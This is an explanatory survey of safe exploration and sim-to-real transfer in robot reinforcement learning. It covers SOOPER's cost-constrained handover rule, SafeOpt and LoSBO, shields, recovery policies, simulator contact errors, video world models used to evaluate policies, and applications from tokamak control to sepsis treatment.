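Among components that can't be updated after simulation, value functions seem to tolerate the reality gap best. A peg near its hole is closer to success than a peg on the floor, even if the simulator gets the friction wrong. A dynamics model is much more sensitive to these errors, but every real step provides data to correct it. SLAC's decoder may tolerate an even cruder simulator than a value function, because the robot can learn which movements still work. Nobody has compared the decoder and a value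 function on the same task.

Keeping the value function fixed also limits how good the robot can become. Levy and colleagues found that the function's estimates can stop distinguishing good real attempts from better ones. They suggest that near-perfect success may require updating the value function selectively, which could bring back the forgetting that SimDist avoids by keeping it fixed.

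## How can a robot try new actions without causing harm?

When a robot keeps learning after simulator training, it has to try actions whose real effects it doesn't know, and some of them may break something. To avoid those, it needs information about danger from a source other than its own accidents.

### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Suppose a robot arm has two untried grips that look equally promising. One is harmless, and the other jams the gripper and breaks it. With no other information, the arm will pick the harmful grip first about half the time, whatever algorithm it uses. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez conclude that no method can completely avoid bad outcomes without outside knowledge. Without it, a method can only try to make failures rarer.

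Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result about agents that learn without resets. If an agent is certain to eventually act optimally in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, then, with probability 1, any given event either happens to the agent or becomes something it can no longer bring about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it has lost so much freedom of action that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

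The agent has to keep trying everything, because any course of action might turn out to be the best one. If it repeatedly tries something with a 1% chance of destroying it, it has a 95% chance of being destroyed within 300 attempts. An agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal, because the definition of optimality compares it only with the best it could still do from its current situation.

The theorem assumes that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also describes what happens over unlimited time, so it doesn't predict how long a particular robot will last. Most importantly, it applies to agents that don't rule out any computable environment in advance. Prior knowledge helps by ruling some out. For example, a robot arm that is given the position of the table's edge doesn't have to move past the edge to find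 it.

A simulator can supply a cautious policy to fall back on, a model that predicts what a new action will do, or an estimate of how dangerous each situation is. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) uses all three.

### How SOOPER decides who is in control

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a limit *d* on the expected total cost, and a prior policy that already stays within that limit. The prior policy performs poorly. It might, for example, take a wide detour around every obstacle. In their simulated tests, they trained it with SPiDR. A new policy learns to do better, and the prior policy takes over when the new one might exceed the limit.

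To judge when that is, SOOPER learns a model of the real system from all the real data so far. The model predicts the next state, *μₙ*(*s*, *a*), and estimates its own uncertainty, *σₙ*(*s*, *a*). In practice, it is a group of neural networks, and the uncertainty is the spread of their predictions. SOOPER uses the model to estimate the cost of taking action *a* now and letting the prior policy π̂ control everything afterwards:

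$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

The term with λ adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain, so the estimate should be too high rather than too low. At each step, the new policy πₙ proposes an action, and the robot follows the rule

$$\text{use }\pi_n\ \text{ if }\ \sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c_{\tau}+\gamma^{t}Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d,\qquad\text{otherwise use }\hat\pi$$

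The sum is the cost the robot has already incurred in this trial. Once the prior policy takes over, it stays in control until the trial ends.

In an invented example without discounting, a robot arm's cost rises the harder it presses on the table, and its budget is 5 points per trial.

| | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 40 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 4.3 | New policy |
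| Step 41 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 5.3 | Prior policy |
| Step 41 of a later trial | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.5 | New policy |

At step 41, the proposed action could push the total above 5, so the robot switches to the prior policy. The switch is still in time because the 4.3 points calculated at step 40 already included the cost of finishing with the prior policy from step 41. The trial's expected cost is therefore at most 4.3. The safety proof repeats this argument for every step, because the robot only takes a new action if enough of the budget remains for the prior policy to finish the trial.

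In the later trial, the arm is in the same situation and the new policy proposes the same action. The model now has more data about such movements, so the penalty is smaller and the rule allows the action. SOOPER thus allows more actions as it learns, even though the limit stays the same.

### Learning to need the prior policy less

The new policy trains inside the learned model, where a collision does no damage. An imagined trial ends as soon as the handover rule would apply, and the new policy then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point. Suppose a fast approach triggers a handover, after which the prior policy would earn 30 points, while a slightly slower approach stays within the budget and earns 50. The new policy learns to slow down because triggering the handover would earn it 20 fewer points.

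This turns a problem with a cost limit into an ordinary RL problem, which standard algorithms can solve. SOOPER also adds a bonus for uncertainty, weighted by κ, to the reward *r̃* in the model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\tilde r_t+\kappa\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

The same uncertainty therefore counts as a bonus in planning, which sends the robot toward situations it knows little about, and as a penalty in the handover rule, which stops the robot when the possible harm gets too high. The rule may block the best policy because the model is too uncertain about a region the policy passes through, and only data from nearby can reduce that uncertainty. Without the bonus, the robot might never collect that data and discover that the policy is safe.

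Earlier methods usually explored without regard to reward until they had enlarged the set of safe policies, and only then learned the task. They could guarantee a good final policy but might perform very badly along the way. SOOPER does both at once, so Wendl and colleagues can bound its cumulative regret over *N* trials:

$$R(N)\ \le\ \mathcal{O}\big(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt N\big)$$

Here Γ is the most that the data could reveal about the system's dynamics, and it grows faster for more complicated dynamics. The average loss per trial is guaranteed to shrink only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of *N*. If Γ grew like the fifth root, the bound would grow like *N*^1.2, which is faster than the number of trials, so it would not guarantee that the average loss shrinks.

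### What the guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within *d* in every training trial. The two theorems, on safety and regret, rest on these assumptions:

- The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus independent Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. (Other noise with similarly rare extremes would also do.)
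- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, which means that they can change only at a known maximum rate as the state or action changes.
- The dynamics belong to a known family of functions, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and their norm in it has a known upper limit. The norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply.
- The model is well calibrated, so the real dynamics always lie within its stated uncertainty, with probability at least 1 − δ.
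- The prior policy stays within the cost limit in every system that is plausible at the start. In the real system, its future cost from any state is also no higher than that of the best policy that respects the limit.
- That best policy stays strictly below the limit and doesn't concentrate its choices too sharply on single actions.

For a simulator, "every system that is plausible at the start" means every system within a known distance of the simulated one. If the real robot lies outside that range, the prior policy may not be safe. Suppose the simulator leaves out a glass shelf that stands in the path of the prior policy's wide detour. When SOOPER switched to the prior policy to avoid danger, it would drive the arm into the shelf. More data would improve its estimate of how harmful the detour is, but it would still have no other policy to fall back on.

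The penalty weight λ is also hard to set in the way the proof requires. The theorem gives

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where *C̄* is at least the highest cost of a single step, *d_S* the number of state components, β the width of the model's confidence range and σ the size of the noise. With *C̄* = 1, γ = 0.99, four components, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 5,940. Even if the model's uncertainty were only 0.001 at every step, the penalties would total 594 points, when the highest possible cost of a trial is 100. The prior policy would always be in control, and the robot would never learn anything new.

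The working version treats λ as an adjustable setting and uses neural networks in place of the theory's models. In one simulated task, larger values of λ kept the cost within the limit more reliably but gave lower rewards. The proof gives a reason for the handover rule, but experiments are needed to show that it works on a robot.

### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with two standard methods for CMDPs and with SAILR, an earlier safe-exploration algorithm that also ends imagined trials when a backup policy takes over. Every method started from the same prior policy, which had been trained under one set of physics, and then continued learning under another. The five simulated tasks included making a humanoid walk and driving a car around obstacles. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five. On each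 task, it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the limit.

The method also kept the cost within the limit on a task in which a cart swings a pole upright using only camera images, and on a navigation task with a prior policy trained from two million recorded steps. It did the same on all the main tasks when the robot's commands contained random errors of up to an eighth of the full action range.

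The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The car chose an action 60 times a second, and each collision added a cost that rose with its speed. Its prior policy came from a simulator. In five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the final policy earned roughly twice as much reward as the prior policy. SOOPER also improved safely on the real car when its prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator.

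Other experiments changed one part of the method at a time. In one, imagined trials no longer ended at a handover, so the new policy received no signal that it was relying on the prior policy, and the robot kept incurring high costs. With the normal version, handovers became rarer during training. SOOPER also learned well from three prior policies with different degrees of caution. But all three were cautious enough for the reality gap in the experiment, so it gives little evidence about how badly SOOPER does when the prior policy is unsafe.

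### A safe average and a safe run

Like SPiDR, SOOPER limits only the expected cost. In the example, the arm had incurred 2.5 points when the prior policy took over, and the expected further cost was at most 1.8. That average could come from a 9% chance of a 20-point accident and a 91% chance of no further cost. The expected total would be 4.3, within the budget of 5, but about one in eleven such trials would end at 22.5 points.

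These trials can still happen, because 1 − δ is the probability that the limit on the average holds throughout training, not that a given run is free of accidents. In the simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues also measured the cost as an average, usually over 128 trials at a time, so a single very bad trial could go unnoticed.

If the only penalty is 1 point for a broken gripper, a limit of 0.001 without discounting allows at most one break per thousand trials on average. Over a thousand trials, the chance of at least one break could be as high as 63%.

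Discounting weakens this protection. With γ = 0.99, a break at step 250 counts as only 0.08 of a break, so a policy could break the gripper at the end of 1.2% of trials and still meet the limit. It makes little sense to count an irreversible accident less because it happens late. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints that hold with high probability in particular states to future work.

### Four other ways to prevent harm

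Safe Bayesian optimization searches for better controller settings while testing only those predicted to be safe. SafeOpt is the best-known example. A shield blocks dangerous actions just before the robot carries them out. A recovery policy steers the robot away from danger, and a human supervisor can take over.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Promise if that knowledge is right | If it came from a wrong simulator |
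|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Some safe settings, and a limit on how irregular the safety measure can be | With high probability, every tested setting is safe | The robot may test unsafe settings |
| Shield | A test for dangerous actions and a safe replacement | No dangerous action reaches the motors | The shield misses some dangers and blocks some harmless actions |
| Recovery policy | An estimate of danger and a policy that leads out of it | The robot escapes if the takeover comes early enough | The takeover may come too late or make things worse |
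| Human supervisor | A person who recognizes danger and can respond in time | No violations if the person always acts correctly | The person can still help, but has to do so more often |

SafeOpt, introduced in 2015, learns how a robot's performance depends on a few controller settings. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to flying robots, starting from controller settings already known to be safe. After each test flight, the algorithm updates a statistical model of performance, with a prediction *μ* and an uncertainty *σ* for every setting *x*. It considers a setting safe if a cautious estimate stays above the safety threshold *h*:

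$$\mu_t(x)-\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \ge\ h$$

SafeOpt picks out the safe settings that might perform best and those that might show further settings to be safe, then tests the one whose results are most uncertain. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several safety constraints at once.

This guarantee applies to every combination of settings the robot tries, so many harmless combinations can't offset a dangerous one, as they could if safety were averaged across combinations. The safety measure for each combination may itself be an average over noisy runs. SafeOpt works only for a few settings, because most versions check every combination on a grid. With 100 values per setting, two settings give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion, while a neural network has thousands of adjustable weights.

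Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that SafeOpt is less safe in practice than its theory suggests. The correct value of β is hard to calculate, so to their knowledge all earlier implementations replaced it with a rule of thumb, usually β = 2, which voids the guarantee. Calculating β correctly also requires an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this limit from what engineers usually know, and their experiments showed significant safety violations when the limit was wrong. SOOPER's theorem assumes a known limit of the same kind for the robot's dynamics, so their objection probably applies there too.

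Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement error. Suppose the safety threshold is 4 and a controller setting scores 10 with an error of at most 1, so its true score is at least 9. If the Lipschitz constant is 20, meaning the score can change by at most 20 points per unit of the setting, every setting within (9 − 4)/20 = 0.25 units is safe. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that the constant could come from a detailed simulation. But if the simulator gives 10 when the real figure is 20, LoSBO will accept settings up to 0.5 units away, where the score could fall to −1. An engineer can at least understand and question a Lipschitz constant, which is much harder with an RKHS norm.

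Shields give the strictest protection in principle, since they check every action. Unlike SLAC's safety penalties, a shield overrides an unsafe action however much reward it would earn. Some checks are simple formulas, such as whether the gripper would leave its permitted area. For more complicated dangers, the shield has to learn what is unsafe and can make mistakes. One such shield that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe predicts harm only for the next step, so it can't prevent dangers that take longer to develop.

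Suppose a car approaches a wall at 3 meters per second and its brakes slow it by 3 meters per second every second. It needs 1.5 meters to stop. At 60 steps per second, it moves 5 centimeters per step, so a shield that checks only one step ahead reacts only when the wall is 5 centimeters away. A shield that accounts for the braking distance reacts in time, but if its estimate of that distance comes from a simulator whose brakes are 50% too strong, the car will start braking 1 meter from the wall and hit it at about 1.7 meters per second.

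Recovery policies work over a longer time horizon. They include the reset policies from *Leave no Trace* and the later methods Recovery RL (2021) and Sim-to-Lab-to-Real (2022). Recovery RL learns from earlier data which situations are close to danger, and a separate policy takes over in those situations. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real trains its backup policy in simulation, then uses it to override dangerous actions in a more realistic training stage. Training a recovery policy in a simulator can avoid many of the failures that would happen if it were learned on the real robot, but if the simulator is inaccurate, the recovery movement may not work on that robot.

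The fallback policy also affects how fast the robot learns. In one simulated test, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of a navigation goal after training the prior policy. A version whose hand-written fallback policy only braked kept the cost within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose prior policy continued toward the goal. Versions that learned the new policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 trials, whichever fallback they used.

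Human supervisors can recognize dangers that nobody put into the simulator, such as a visitor's hand near the gripper. In HIL-SERL, a 2025 successor to SERL, a person watches the arm during training and takes over when it goes wrong, and the algorithm learns from these corrections. Supervision can guarantee no violations only if the person always responds correctly and in time. In the braking example, the car travels another 1.5 meters if the supervisor takes half a second to react, so they have to notice the problem at least 3 meters from the wall.

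Cohen and colleagues study human supervision theoretically with an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it lets a mentor choose the actions, and it does this less often over time. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to become the best possible agent. Because it tries only what the mentor tries, it avoids the reckless exploration in their theorem, but it is only as safe as the mentor and may miss anything good that the mentor never thought of.

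### Few accidents can mean little activity

A low accident count doesn't prove that a learning method is safe, because a robot that never moves also has no accidents. Real-robot data in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Asayesh, Darani and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the problem. The paper's method, TIGER, gets its prior knowledge from human demonstrations instead of a simulator. A policy that copies the demonstrations predicts the next few movements, and the learner earns a small extra reward for moving toward the predicted position. Before real practice begins, TIGER pretrains the critic to give low values to unfamiliar actions, but lowers the values less for actions that lead in the predicted direction.

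Asayesh and colleagues counted unsafe events while a Franka arm learned to pick up a block and open a drawer, with ten demonstrations for each task. An unsafe event occurred when the gripper stayed outside a permitted box for several steps or the robot's controller failed. Either one ended the trial and forced a reset. For the block task, the box measured 35 by 70 by 95 centimeters. The count left out some kinds of harm, such as dropping the block or pressing hard inside the box without making the controller fail.

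Pretraining substantially reduced early resets. Without it, TIGER explored more widely and left the box more often. IBRL also caused fewer early violations than TIGER without pretraining, but Asayesh and colleagues attribute this partly to its slower start on the task. DSRL, which learns only to steer a fixed policy copied from demonstrations, had few violations too. The researchers attribute that to the cautious behavior it inherited, which can also limit how much it improves. Each method had only two training runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

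Violation counts can be misleading. Suppose one learner leaves the box 6 times in its first 100 trials and succeeds 60 times, while another leaves it twice and succeeds 5 times. The second learner has fewer violations, but it has 0.4 per success compared with 0.1 for the first. It may also have only delayed its violations, since it still has to learn the parts of the task where the arm can leave the box. A fairer comparison would count all violations until each learner reaches the same success rate. TIGER needed about 8,000 steps to learn the block task and 7,000 to learn the drawer task, while the other methods needed roughly 12,000, so they had more time to accumulate violations before they finished learning.

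With SOOPER, the race car earned about twice as much reward by the end of training, while its average cost stayed within the limit. The car must have been reaching the goal more effectively, so inactivity is less likely to explain these results.

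## What do simulators get wrong, and how far does the approach work outside robot laboratories?

Physics simulators predict how a robot will move much better than they predict what will happen when it touches something. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) compared several physics engines with motion-capture recordings of a real arm and concluded that simulating the arm's own movement was largely solved, but that contact between objects still needed considerable work. An engineer can measure the length and mass of an arm's links once, but whether a cube slips depends on how two surfaces deform and grip over a few milliseconds, which simulators simplify heavily to run fast.

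Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, trace the reality gap to four groups of causes: the physics, the sensors, the motors and their controllers, and the design of the whole system. They distinguish it from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and on the real robot:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

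A large reality gap doesn't always cause a large performance gap, because a policy may never encounter the things the simulator gets wrong. A bad policy can also have a small performance gap. For example, a robot that never moves may have a performance gap of zero because it scores zero in both the simulator and the real world.

### Contact and friction

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) measured contact errors in three popular simulators using recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimeter acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They adjusted the friction, stiffness and damping in each simulator to match the recordings as closely as possible. In a separate test, they tilted the surface and measured a real friction coefficient of 0.18.

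| Simulator | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.35 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.49 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.51 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

Acosta and colleagues considered this surprisingly accurate for impacts with little bounce, although the simulators generally failed to reproduce the bounce. An error of one or two centimeters is harmless if the cube only has to land on the table, but a gripper that closes two centimeters from the cube may miss it.

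None of the best-fitting friction values equals the measured one, probably because the friction value also compensates for each simulator's other simplifications. An engineer who enters the correctly measured friction may therefore get a less accurate simulation. Domain randomization can also miss the best value. A range of 50% either side of the measured friction, from 0.09 to 0.27, includes the best settings for Drake and MuJoCo but not for Bullet. According to Acosta and colleagues, engineers rarely randomize any contact property other than friction and often choose the stiffness to make the simulator fast. Their figures describe the simulators of 2021, which may have improved since.

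An error in friction is more serious when the robot has to stand on the surface. Levy and colleagues tested their four-legged robot on a slope covered in Teflon, with its feet wrapped in plastic to make them slide more easily. On a recorded walk across the slope, the world model trained in simulation had an average prediction error of 0.076, on a scale internal to the model, because it predicted that the feet would grip. Training on real data cut the error by three quarters, to 0.019.

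### Soft objects, motors, cameras and people

Most robot simulators treat every object as perfectly rigid. In the same experiments, the robot had to cross two overlapping pads of memory foam, each 5 centimeters thick, but the simulator didn't model how foam gives way under a foot. Before it had any real data, the robot crossed the pads in only 5 of 15 trials. Adjusting existing parameters such as friction and mass can't remove this error, because the simulated floor stays rigid whatever their values.

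Simulated motors usually produce the commanded force at once, while real motors take time. Aljalbout and colleagues put the delay from the power electronics alone at hundreds of microseconds, which is short next to a control step of 20 milliseconds, but gears, filters and communication add to it. If the total delay is 40 milliseconds and the arm is moving at half a meter per second, the arm travels another 2 centimeters before it responds to a command to stop. Acosta and colleagues ran a second experiment with a two-legged robot landing from jumps, and gave the simulators the forces measured at the motors instead of the commanded ones to keep this delay from affecting their results.

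Batteries cause a similar error. A battery's voltage drops under heavy load and as the battery ages, which lowers the maximum force a motor can produce. Simulators rarely include this, so a legged robot may learn a jump in simulation that it can perform only with a fresh battery.

Camera images differ from rendered ones in many small ways, including lens flare, distortion during fast movement, and noise that depends on the light. Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth measurements usually transfer better than color images, though simulated depth sensors also leave out many real errors. It is often hard to tell how much image differences contribute to a robot's failures. For example, As and colleagues attribute their arm's failed grasps to both contact and images, without separating the two.

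Simulated people are cruder still, and typically follow fixed paths or react to the robot in a few simple ways. If a simulated person always steps back when the arm comes within half a meter, the policy can learn to clear its path by reaching toward people. But a real person who is leaning on the table and looking away won't step back.

### How a policy profits from an error

The arm in that example has learned to exploit a mistake in the simulator. Reinforcement learning (RL) is good at finding such mistakes because it reinforces whatever earns reward, even when the reward comes from faulty physics. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation this way and then endanger the robot and the people near it. In one published case, WSRL succeeded at a simulated door task with movements that no real hand could make.

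An invented example with real measurements shows how it can happen. Suppose a crude simulator checks for contact only every 10 milliseconds and pushes overlapping objects apart like a spring. The arm earns reward whenever the cube is in the air. If the policy drives the cube down at 1 meter per second, the cube can sink 10 millimeters into the tabletop before the simulator notices. With the stiffness that Acosta and colleagues fitted for Drake, 10,800 newtons per meter, the spring then releases

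$$\tfrac12 k\delta^2=\tfrac12\times 10{,}800\times 0.01^2=0.54\ \text{joules}$$

That energy, which the simulator created from nothing, is enough to throw the 0.37-kilogram cube about 15 centimeters into the air. Drake itself handles contact more carefully. The real cube rebounds at about an eighth of its landing speed, so it would rise less than a millimeter. The policy has learned to slam the cube into the table, which earns almost no reward on the real arm and could break the gripper.

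The spring's energy grows with the square of how far the cube sinks, so a shorter time step reduces it a lot. At the 1,480 steps per second that Acosta and colleagues used, the cube would sink 0.7 millimeters and the spring would lift it by about the same distance, but the simulator would have to compute about 15 times as many steps.

Planning with a learned model has the same weakness, even if the model's errors are random. Suppose a planner compares 500 action sequences that would each earn 0.5 points, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.8 on average, so the planner picks a sequence predicted to earn about 0.8 points and gets 0.5. This does no harm when the sequences are equally good, but if a few were dangerous and the model overrated those, the planner would favor them. Levy and colleagues trained their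 world model on simulated mistakes partly because planning tends to lead to situations where the model has too little data.

### Simulators learned from video

Engineers can train a network to predict what the robot's cameras will show, instead of writing equations for foam or cloth. These video world models have improved quickly since 2025. So far, researchers have used them mainly to test policies, and the tests show how reliable the models would be for training.

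*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes a simulator built from Veo 2, a model trained on a large collection of videos to generate new ones. Veo 2 makes a video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The team trained the model further on robot recordings so that it could generate the camera images that should follow, given the current image and a series of future robot positions. It generates the views from all four of the robot's cameras together to keep them consistent.

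In each test, the model generates images, the policy uses them to choose the robot's next movements, and the model generates images of the result. This continues for 8 seconds, and a person judges whether the robot completed the task. Nobody has to specify physical properties such as the stiffness of a lunch bag, but nothing guarantees that the generated videos follow the laws of physics. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

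### Does success in the video predict real success?

Researchers usually report two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), counts how badly the model misorders policies:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbb 1\big[\text{the model puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\big]$$

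where *R* is a policy's real success rate. Suppose three policies really succeed 90%, 70% and 40% of the time. If the model predicts 60%, 65% and 20%, it swaps the first two, which are 0.2 apart. The MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13.

Now suppose the model predicts 45%, 35% and 20%. The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, although every prediction is half the real value. These predictions are good enough for choosing the best of the three policies, but they don't help in deciding whether that policy is safe to use, because the model predicts a failure rate of 55% when the real one is 10%.

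The Veo model has this kind of error. The team compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on a two-armed robot. The model ranked the policies well but predicted success rates that were too low. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt the strongest policy's performance most, a changed background less, and extra objects on the table least.

Other video models err in the opposite direction. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. *PlayWorld* (2026), which learned from a robot's unsupervised play, predicted real success rates with a correlation of 0.88. The paper also showed how a model can generate a false success after a failed attempt, which distorts the result. An earlier system, described in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), preserved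 the ranking of policies and reproduced arm movements well but, like physics engines, had trouble with realistic contact between objects.

The highest correlation, 0.983, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), whose model also learns how attempts fail. Six policies ran in 90 matched sessions each, and a language model judged success from the generated videos. The world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to generated images. This was an easier test than running the policy inside the model. Six policies are also too few to justify reporting the correlation to three decimal places.

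*DreamTrue* (2026) checked its model against a physics simulator instead of a real robot, so its results say nothing directly about reality.

| Model | Comparison | Agreement | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | Over 1,600 real trials | Ranked eight policies well | Success too low |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real trials per policy | Correlation 0.88 | Some invented successes |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 5 real trials per task and policy | Better than an earlier model | Success too high |
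| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 540 real trials | Correlation 0.983 | Little effect on the ranking |
| *DreamTrue* | Physics simulator | Rank correlation 0.94 | Almost none on average |

Video models run faster when they remove noise in fewer steps, but this can also make them less accurate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared five models on 17 tasks and found that, with only two denoising steps, some ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order. Models trained to make their internal summaries predictable over time kept the right order. RL in a video model would need a very large number of simulated steps, so developers would be tempted to use the fast settings.

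### Why rare failures are the hardest to predict

Suppose a gripper jams once in a thousand grasps and a model learns from 2,000 recorded grasps. The recordings will contain two jams on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. Even with two examples, a model that always predicts a normal grasp is right 99.9% of the time, so learning to predict jams would barely improve its accuracy on the training data. Demonstration data make the problem worse, because people usually record successful attempts.

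The published errors fit this pattern. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* was least accurate for policies that often failed, because it showed failed grasps as completed. The line that best fits its predictions is

$$\text{predicted success}=0.919\times\text{actual success}+0.087$$

A policy that never succeeds would score about 9% in this model. The improved version reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. These comparisons involved ordinary failures, which are common in tests. A failure that never appears in the data could be much harder to predict, and the comparisons would not reveal that error because they don't include such failures either.

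Video models can still help people look for danger. The Google DeepMind team used image-editing software to add hazards to pictures of real scenes, then ran a policy in the resulting videos. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with a pair of scissors still lying on it. These failures harmed nobody in video, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way when the team repeated both scenes with real props. However, the team doesn't report what share of predicted dangers were real or what share of real dangers the model missed. An accident in a video is therefore a good reason to investigate, but even a hundred videos without one are only weak evidence that the policy is safe.

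### Plasma, balloons and commercial robots

Simulator training has worked on some machines outside robotics laboratories, mostly where the physics is well understood or there is plenty of past data. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a policy trained entirely in simulation had controlled the plasma in a research tokamak in Lausanne. It set the voltages of all 19 control coils and held the plasma in several configurations, including two separate plasmas at once. The researchers designed the training to keep the policy away from conditions their simulator modeled poorly.

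Some plasma instabilities are too complicated to simulate quickly from equations. In 2024, a Princeton-led team reported, also in *Nature*, that it had trained a controller in a model learned from earlier experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The controller then steered the plasma in the real machine away from a disruptive instability. Both results come from short experiments on research machines, where a failed run wastes expensive machine time but does not affect a power station.

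Stratospheric balloons can steer only by rising or sinking into a wind that blows the right way. Researchers at Google and Loon, a sister company that used balloons to provide internet access, trained a policy on simulated flights through past weather, adding random variations because wind records are incomplete. In 2020 they reported a 39-day test over the Pacific in which the policy kept balloons near their targets better than Loon's previous controller. Their parent company, Alphabet, announced in January 2021 that it was closing Loon for commercial reasons, so the policy never had a long operating record.

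According to Aljalbout and colleagues, transfer from simulation played a key role in drone-racing policies that beat human champions. A race is a demanding test of speed, but the course is known and nobody is in the way.

Commercial robots use simulator training too. Boston Dynamics announced in 2024 that Spot, its four-legged robot, would combine a simulator-trained policy with a conventional controller, which limits how much depends on the learned policy. To judge how many costly mistakes this prevents, outsiders would need the number of falls and interventions per hour before and after the change. Simulator training also doesn't always transfer well to commercially available robots. Of the four robots in the *RESET* tests, the Unitree G1, a humanoid that anyone can buy, had by far the largest drop in performance from simulation to reality.

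### When there is no usable simulator

For most medical treatments, nobody can build a simulator that predicts how a particular patient will respond. Two patients with the same measurements may react differently to a drug, and a doctor can't reset a patient and try again. Insulin dosing is a partial exception. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers, though not for trials in people.

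Elsewhere in medicine, researchers usually train policies on records of past treatment. In 2018, a group from Imperial College London, MIT and other institutions described in *Nature Medicine* a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The policy learned to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from intensive-care records. The researchers evaluated it on other patients' records and did not use it to treat anyone.

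To estimate how well a new policy π would have done, they can give more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what π would have chosen. If β is the doctors' own policy, a patient's weight is

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose doctors chose each of two doses half the time, while the new policy always chooses the higher one. After ten decisions, about one patient in 1,024 will have received the higher dose every time. In 10,000 records that is about ten patients, each with a weight of 1,024. One more death among them changes the estimate by about ten percentage points.

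More records would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't correct for information that is missing from them. If doctors gave the higher dose to patients who looked worse, and nobody recorded how they looked, the higher dose will seem more harmful than it is. A good estimate from records can therefore justify a careful clinical trial but can't replace one. The records can help make mistakes in the trial rarer, but those mistakes would still affect real patients, so the trial also needs limits on what the policy may do, supervision by doctors, and rules for stopping early if patients are harmed.

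### What published tests leave out

Even where a simulator exists, published tests provide more evidence about success than about harm. As and colleagues used three random seeds for each setting, as did the SimLauncher experiments, while TIGER had only two training runs per method on the real arm. Levy and colleagues calculated each success rate from 15 or 20 trials. In the video-model studies, the number of real trials per policy ranged from 5 on each task to an average of at least 200 for the Veo model.

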